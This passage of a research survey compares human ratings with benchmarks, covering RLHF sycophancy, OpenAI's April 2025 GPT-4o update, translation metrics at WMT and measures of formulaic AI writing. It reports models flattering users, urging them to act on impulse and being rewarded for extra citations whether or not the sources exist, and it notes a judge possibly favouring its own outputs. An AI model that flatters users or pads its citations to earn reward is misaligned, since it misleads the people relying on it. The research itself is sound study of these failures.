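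Some of the harm came from literally true statements, such as praise for an investment fund's past returns that didn't mention its high risk. Answers that misled in this way lowered the purchase score by about 0.49 before RLHF and by 0.89 after it. A program that checks an answer claim by claim, as FActScore does, could give such an answer a perfect score.

Benchmark scores and human preference can both improve after reinforcement learning. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a trained model scored higher on automatic benchmarks than the untrained model. A majority of human raters also preferred the trained model's answer in 50.7% of comparisons and the untrained model's in 8.7%. However, the raters were few and not experts, and the comparison did not test whether the remaining wrong answers had become more convincing.

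### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A well-known case outside the laboratory involved ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The company saw a problem by Sunday, April 27, changed the model's standing instructions that night, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes the withdrawn model as "overly flattering or agreeable" and attributes this to too much focus on short-term feedback.

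OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, reported that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward that limited sycophancy. The company did not isolate the effect of the ratings.

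Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. Users in a small trial also seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of the positive response from users, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

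In this case, human approval and the benchmarks agreed, but neither revealed the problem. Their agreement is weak evidence that a model has a quality no benchmark measures. OpenAI published no figures, so it is unclear how far approval rose or whether the model made more false claims. The faults OpenAI described are mostly failures of helpfulness.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to treat hallucination, deception and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good, and to rely more on hands-on testing. It also planned an early trial for users who volunteer to give feedback, and said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight in training.

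### How a slight preference for agreement can grow

The people who rated GPT-4o's answers had also asked the questions, whereas Wen and colleagues' evaluators judged answers to questions someone else had written. A commentary on the update in the newsletter Interconnects argued that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. Chandna and colleagues also distinguish between feedback from users and from hired annotators, and are more confident that user feedback has misled real systems.

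*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) measured how often people in three preference datasets chose the more agreeable answer. Overall, preferred answers were only modestly more agreeable. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, who ask their own questions, often favoured answers that validated the user. So did the crowdworkers in Anthropic's dataset of conversations, who judged answers as if the requests were their own. But raters in the third dataset, Community Alignment, often chose against answers that validated the user. This weakens the simple explanation that models flatter users because raters generally like agreement.

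Even a modest preference can have a large effect after training, however. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show mathematically that the direction of the change depends on whether agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than other answers. The size of the change can be calculated for a simple case. At the optimum of the standard RLHF objective, the probability of an answer is proportional to

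π₀ × e^(r/β),

where π₀ is the answer's probability before training, r is its reward and β is the strength of the drift penalty.

Suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 30% of the time, and raters prefer the agreeing answer in 52.5% of comparisons. In a Bradley–Terry reward model, that preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.1. If the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.05 and the answers differ in no other way that affects the reward, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by e², or about 7.4, so the model then agrees 76% of the time.

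A reward can amplify other surface features, such as the number of citations, in the same way. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a simple preference model chose a further-trained model's answer over its base version's in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, 856 of 904 pairs were ties. People did not rate these answers, but a reward like this would encourage a model to cite more, whether or not the sources existed.

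Shapira and colleagues propose penalizing the reward for answers that agree with the user by just enough to stop agreement from increasing. In the example above, the penalty would be 0.1. But users are often right. If most of the beliefs in a dataset are true, raters may have good reason to prefer agreement, and penalizing all agreement would make the model less likely to confirm true beliefs.

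## Fluency ratings in translation and across languages

Fluency should be the easiest quality for people and automatic scores to agree on, because raters need no outside sources to notice clumsy or ungrammatical text. Researchers have tested this longest in machine translation, where the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has people rate translations from many systems, then ranks automatic metrics by how well they match the ratings.

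### One faulty sentence, two protocols

Suppose a system translates a French leaflet's instruction to take two tablets before meals as "Take two tablet after meals." An annotator using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) marks each error in the text and gives it a category and a severity. Here "after" is a major accuracy error and "tablet" is a minor grammatical one. With the common penalties of 5 points for a major error and 1 for a minor one, the sentence scores 6, compared with 0 for a perfect translation.

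Error span annotation (ESA) is quicker. The annotator marks the same two words as major and minor errors, without categories, and then gives the translation a score from 0 to 100. The score is not calculated from the marks. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) sets a range of 45 to 60 for a translation that conveys the main ideas with noticeable inaccuracies, and 0 to 20 for one that violates the meaning. One annotator might give the leaflet 50 because most of it is right, and another might give it 10 because patients would take their tablets at the wrong time.

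When two professional translators scored the same English-to-Japanese translation, their scores differed by 13 to 20 points on average, depending on the version of the protocol. Zouhar and colleagues therefore show annotators several translations of a document side by side. With three translations at a time instead of one, the average time per passage fell from 78 to 54 seconds and the average disagreement from 20 to 17 points. WMT (2026) adopted side-by-side scores as the standard for testing metrics.

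ESA is less useful than MQM for studying fluency. Its scale combines meaning and naturalness in one number, and annotators mark errors without categorizing them, so researchers can't extract a separate fluency score as they can with MQM.

### Fluency and accuracy as separate scores

Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, sorted MQM's error categories into fluency and adequacy, which is how well a translation conveys the meaning of the source. The leaflet loses 5 points for adequacy and 1 for fluency. Adequacy differs from factuality because a faithful translation of a false sentence is still adequate.

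In five WMT test sets from 2023 and 2024, 26% to 33% of system pairs had one system that was better on adequacy and another that was better on fluency. A metric that gives each system a single score has to contradict one of the two rankings for every such pair. Commonly used metrics mostly lean towards adequacy.

In WMT's own tests, a ranking based only on adequacy errors would have put 96% of pairs in the same order as the full MQM score, on average, compared with 76% for a ranking based only on fluency errors. A metric could therefore ignore fluency and still match the human ranking almost perfectly.

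Adequacy dominates because the systems differ more in it. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, express the balance as

β = σₐ² / (σₐ² + σ_f²),

where σₐ² and σ_f² are the variances of the systems' adequacy and fluency scores. A value of 0.5 means that the systems differ equally in both. The variances that Shayegh, Peter and colleagues published give values between 0.69 and 0.88 for their five test sets.

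Some of this imbalance may reflect a reasonable judgement that mistranslations are more serious than awkward phrasing, but some of it depends on which systems take part. If they all write well and differ mainly in accuracy, the test will favour metrics that detect inaccuracy. Shayegh and Kazemi propose giving some systems more weight than others until β reaches a chosen value, while keeping the weights as even as possible. A hospital that translates leaflets and a publisher that translates novels could then use the same human ratings to choose different metrics.

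### How well metrics matched people in 2026

WMT's 2026 results use two measures of agreement. For single translations, the organisers correlate differences in human scores with differences in the metric's scores. For whole systems, they use soft pairwise accuracy, which compares how confident the two sets of scores are that one system is better than another:

soft pairwise accuracy = average over pairs of (1 − |human confidence − metric confidence|).

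If the human scores give 99% confidence that system A is better than system B and the metric's scores give 70%, the pair contributes 0.71. Even a metric that gave 50% for every pair, and so never distinguished between systems, would score at least 0.5.

The table shows averages over eight translation directions, which *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reprints from the WMT findings.

| Metric | Method | Single translations | Whole systems |
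|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Model judge, no reference | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Model judge, no reference | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET22 | Trained on human ratings, uses a reference | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | Counts character runs shared with a reference | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| gemba-poly (Llama 3.3 70B) | Model judge, no reference | 0.510 | 0.884 |
| COMETKiwi22 | Trained on human ratings, no reference | 0.426 | 0.724 |

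The best model judges matched people most closely on both measures, but their lead was much larger for single translations. For ranking whole systems, chrF, which only counts matching characters, came within 0.034 of the best judge in the table. It also beat gemba-poly on both measures, so language-model judges did not always score better.

A year earlier, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reported that large language models ranked systems well but were worse than reference-based metrics on single translations. The 2026 judges are newer models, which may explain the change. But WMT also changed how it collects human ratings, so the two years are not directly comparable.

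### Where metrics fail among strong systems

The score of 0.92 for whole systems is an average over pairs that are easy to rank and pairs that are hard to rank. In the Khmer study, a benchmark nearly always distinguished strong models from weak ones but was little better than chance at comparing two strong models. An average over all of WMT's systems could hide a similar weakness.

Human translations no longer set an upper limit on quality. In Zouhar and colleagues' main experiment, professional annotators rated ten English-to-Japanese translations, one of them by a professional translator. The human translation ranked between third and fifth, depending on how many translations appeared together, and always below those by Gemini 2.5 Pro and the specialised system Algharb. A metric that rewards similarity to a human reference translation may therefore penalise a better translation for differing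 from it.

Metrics that don't use a reference translation have their own biases. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a model judge that ranked systems in 21 language pairs. Machine translations corrected by a person had the best average rank, 1.3, while translations a person wrote from scratch averaged 13.3. The corrected translations may have been more polished, or the judge may have preferred text that stays close to the source's structure, as machine translation tends to, and penalised human translators' freer choices. FACET's developers wrote before the human scores were available and could not tell which explanation was right.

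Developers can also build a metric into a translation system, which then generates many translations and keeps the one the metric scores highest. This raises the system's score on that metric and probably on similar ones. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that their automatic ranking might favour such systems and that the human ranking would replace it. For 2026, WMT planned to have people rate all the systems, with no automatic pre-selection.

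Different judges can also rank different systems first. Tencent scored leading models with its TransRubric method, in which a model judge lists each error with its type and severity. Tencent had checked the method against WMT's human scores using Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge, but it used DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5 for its ranking. Those two judges ranked DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash first, at 94.1, and Claude Opus 5.5 fourth, at 91.8. With another method and GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, Claude came first, at 83.3, and DeepSeek fourth, at 82.7.

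DeepSeek's model may have favoured its own translations, although it gained no clear advantage when it translated without reasoning first. Tencent's human evaluations covered only game and image translation, so they don't show which order is right for general translation.

People find these comparisons hard too. Tencent asked ten professional annotators to score three translations of each of 217 Chinese or English texts. Experts then revised the scores, and the average of the revised scores became the standard. On average, an annotator ranked two translations in the same order as the standard only 54.7% of the time. TransRubric did so 59.9% of the time, placing fourth among the 11 raters. The standard came from the annotators' own scores, so if anything the test favoured them.

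TransRubric's scores also varied much less, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points across ten runs on the same translation, compared with 15.6 across the ten annotators. But this compares one program with ten different people, and a program can repeat the same mistake on every run.

### Chat answers in 47 languages

Unlike a translation, a chatbot's answer usually has no source text to compare it with. In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) studied whether chatbots' answers read as if a native speaker had written them. They wrote prompts that evoke a local setting, such as asking politely for a second helping at a friend's family gathering, and had native speakers adapt them to 47 language varieties, including several kinds of English and Spanish. Models such as GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick then wrote two answers to each prompt.

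At least three people from the region rated both answers from 1 to 5. They had passed a screening test and followed a detailed rubric for the one quality the prompt was meant to test.

| Quality | What raters consider | Average rating | Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Coherent, clear and grammatical | 4.01 | 0.82 |
| Tone | Helpful, insightful, engaging and fair | 3.48 | 0.86 |
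| Localised tone | Suits local expressions and culture | 3.89 | 0.83 |
| Localised factuality | Factual, complete and grounded in local context | 3.82 | 0.84 |

MENLO's "tone" is close to helpfulness as the term is used here, and its factuality score is also higher for more complete responses. Agreement was high for all four qualities, and no higher for fluency than for the others. Much of this agreement is probably due to the rubrics and training. In Pariksha, an earlier dataset in ten languages, agreement was only 0.54.

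Raters who agree closely on factuality may still be wrong, because people from the same region may share a mistaken belief about a local festival. Because each prompt tested only one quality, MENLO can't show whether the most fluent answers were also the most factual.

Whitehouse and colleagues then had eight models rate nearly 1,800 of the pairs and checked whether the models' ratings produced the same outcome as the human ratings: a win for the first item, a win for the second, or a tie. Random guessing would match the human outcome a third of the time. The results below pool the four qualities.

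| Judge | One answer at a time | Both answers together |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 41.7% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 42.2% | 59.1% |
| o3 | 45.1% | 58.7% |
| GPT-4o | 42.9% | 58.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.9% | 50.5% |

Seeing both answers helped every judge more than seeing three graded examples did. Detailed rubrics helped mainly when the judge saw one answer at a time. Judges seem to need something to compare an answer with, and a second answer works better for this than a written description of the scale.

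None of these judges matched the human annotators, but a version of Llama 4 Scout trained on MENLO's ratings reached a similar level of agreement. The researchers also used a smaller trained judge as the reward for improving a chat model, Qwen3-4B. Both people and model judges found the new answers better, but the model judges put the gain 0.6 points higher than people did.

### School exams and grammar correction in Estonian

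Benchmarks that directly test knowledge of a language may not be the best predictors of fluency. The *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* includes seven tests built from Estonian sources. Scores on the school exams most closely matched how people voted when comparing anonymous answers, while scores on two writing tests matched much less closely.

| Test | How the program scores it | Correlation with human ratings |
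|---|---|---|
| School exams | Fixed answer key | 0.86 |
| Grammar correction | Match with a corrected sentence | 0.48 |
| News summaries | Word overlap with a human summary | 0.44 |

Grammar correction did worse than exams in subjects such as physics and history, possibly in part because the scoring rewards similarity to a single correction or summary even though many would be acceptable. The exams use multiple-choice questions, which avoid this problem. They also test language, since 484 of the 1,614 questions come from exams in Estonian as a second language.

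Correcting a student's sentence is also a different skill from writing a good answer. A model could write fluent Estonian and still miss a student's mistake or change a correct sentence. The human raters chose the answer they thought was better overall, so even a perfect test of fluency might correlate only moderately with their choices.

The differences between the tests may not be real, because people rated only a few of the benchmark's 26 chat models. Even with ten models, a correlation of 0.48 could not be distinguished from zero, and the gap between 0.86 and 0.48 could easily be chance.

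Evidence from other languages supports the narrower point that tests written for a language predict human ratings better than translated ones. The Estonian researchers cite a study in which local benchmarks, such as a Chinese counterpart of MMLU, correlated with human judgements at 0.68, and translated benchmarks at 0.47 to 0.49. For Korean, another study found correlations of 0.94 for a local version of MMLU and 0.86 for a translation. Translation can introduce errors, and a translated test's questions are still about the culture it came from.

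### Text that is correct but formulaic

In English, grammatical errors are now so rare that they hardly distinguish one model from another. Even in 2023, crowdworkers marked them in only about 1% of texts. But fluency also includes naturalness, and a text without errors can still read as though a machine wrote it.

In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (May 2026), Anand, Singh and colleagues tested whether the training that turns a base model into an assistant makes its writing less like human text. They had both versions of a model continue the opening of a human text, such as a news article or a college essay. They kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human continuation.

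The first measure was how much of a continuation also appears word for word in a large collection of text from before 2023. For each word, a program finds the longest run starting there that occurs in the collection, and then averages the lengths of these runs:

overlap density = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_N) / N.

If a five-word text appears in full in the collection, the runs are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 words long, and the density is 3. In all five kinds of writing, human text had the highest density, followed by text from the base models and then text from the assistants.

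The second measure was how often AI-text detectors flagged the continuations. Pangram, the most accurate detector in the study, flagged 98.5% of the assistants' texts and 9.2% of the base models'. The assistants and base models had received different kinds of prompt, but when Anand and colleagues gave three pairs of models identical prompts, the assistants' detection rates were still 31 to 90 percentage points higher.

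But the assistants' texts scored better on fluency, which the study defined as grammaticality, coherence and readability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared 50 sets of continuations and preferred the assistant's to the base model's 94% of the time on fluency and 97% on relevance. Each set also included a third version that the researchers had altered to sound less like AI.

People then made 60 comparisons as a check. For all three pairs of versions, they agreed with the judge about which was better on both fluency and relevance. But the judge scored the assistants an average of 1.69 points higher than the base models for fluency and 2.82 higher for relevance, while people scored them 0.86 and 1.00 higher. As in MENLO, the model judge favored the same versions as people but apparently exaggerated the difference, although 60 comparisons are too few to measure the difference precisely.

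The same training made text more fluent by one definition and easier to recognise as AI-written. This doesn't establish that readers find the text unnatural, because a detector may respond to patterns that people don't notice or mind, and nobody in the study rated naturalness separately.

SlopBench tries to count patterns that readers could notice. Roongta and colleagues gave 18 models 112 everyday writing tasks, such as declining a discount or thanking a supplier, and had each model do every task up to ten times. Each model gets four scores from 0 to 100, which the researchers combine as

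0.35 × excess length + 0.30 × repeated openings + 0.20 × uniform paragraphs + 0.15 × stock phrasing.

A higher total means more formulaic writing. To score openings, a program takes the first five words of each of a model's answers to a task and finds the share of answers that have the most common opening. If four out of ten answers have it, the share is 0.4. Ten different openings would still give a share of 0.1, so the program subtracts 0.1 and rescales the result, which gives (0.4 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1), or 33 out of 100.

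Models differed most on this measure. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the lowest score, 25, while Mistral Large scored 91, which means about nine in ten of its answers to a typical task began with the same five words. Some repetition is reasonable, since emails to Carol should probably all start with "Hi Carol", but removing greetings and headings lowered Mistral Large's score only to 90.

The combined score had almost no correlation with the ratings from SlopBench's public voting site (Spearman's rho = −0.07, 95% interval −0.52 to 0.41). If both measured the same thing, the correlation would be strongly negative, because a high rating there means that voters found the writing less sloppy. The weak correlation may only reflect noise in the votes. Roongta and colleagues simulated voting on 18 equally sloppy models, and 15 of the 18 real ratings fell within the range that chance would usually produce.

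Two more checks failed to support the ranking. Pangram labelled all 18 texts in a sample as entirely AI-generated, so it could not rank them. Every model used a more varied vocabulary than the human texts from the same medium, so variety is a poor sign of human writing, although it was associated with more votes on Compar:IA. Variety also doesn't rule out repetition, since Mistral Large was repetitive despite having about average variety.

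Roongta and colleagues recommend about 4,500 balanced comparisons and at least 46 models for a better test. That would make the ratings more precise, but voters still couldn't see most of the repetition, because they compare only one answer from each model. An opening can look fine in that answer even if the model's other nine answers start the same way. Someone who uses the same model every day would be much more likely to notice the repetition.
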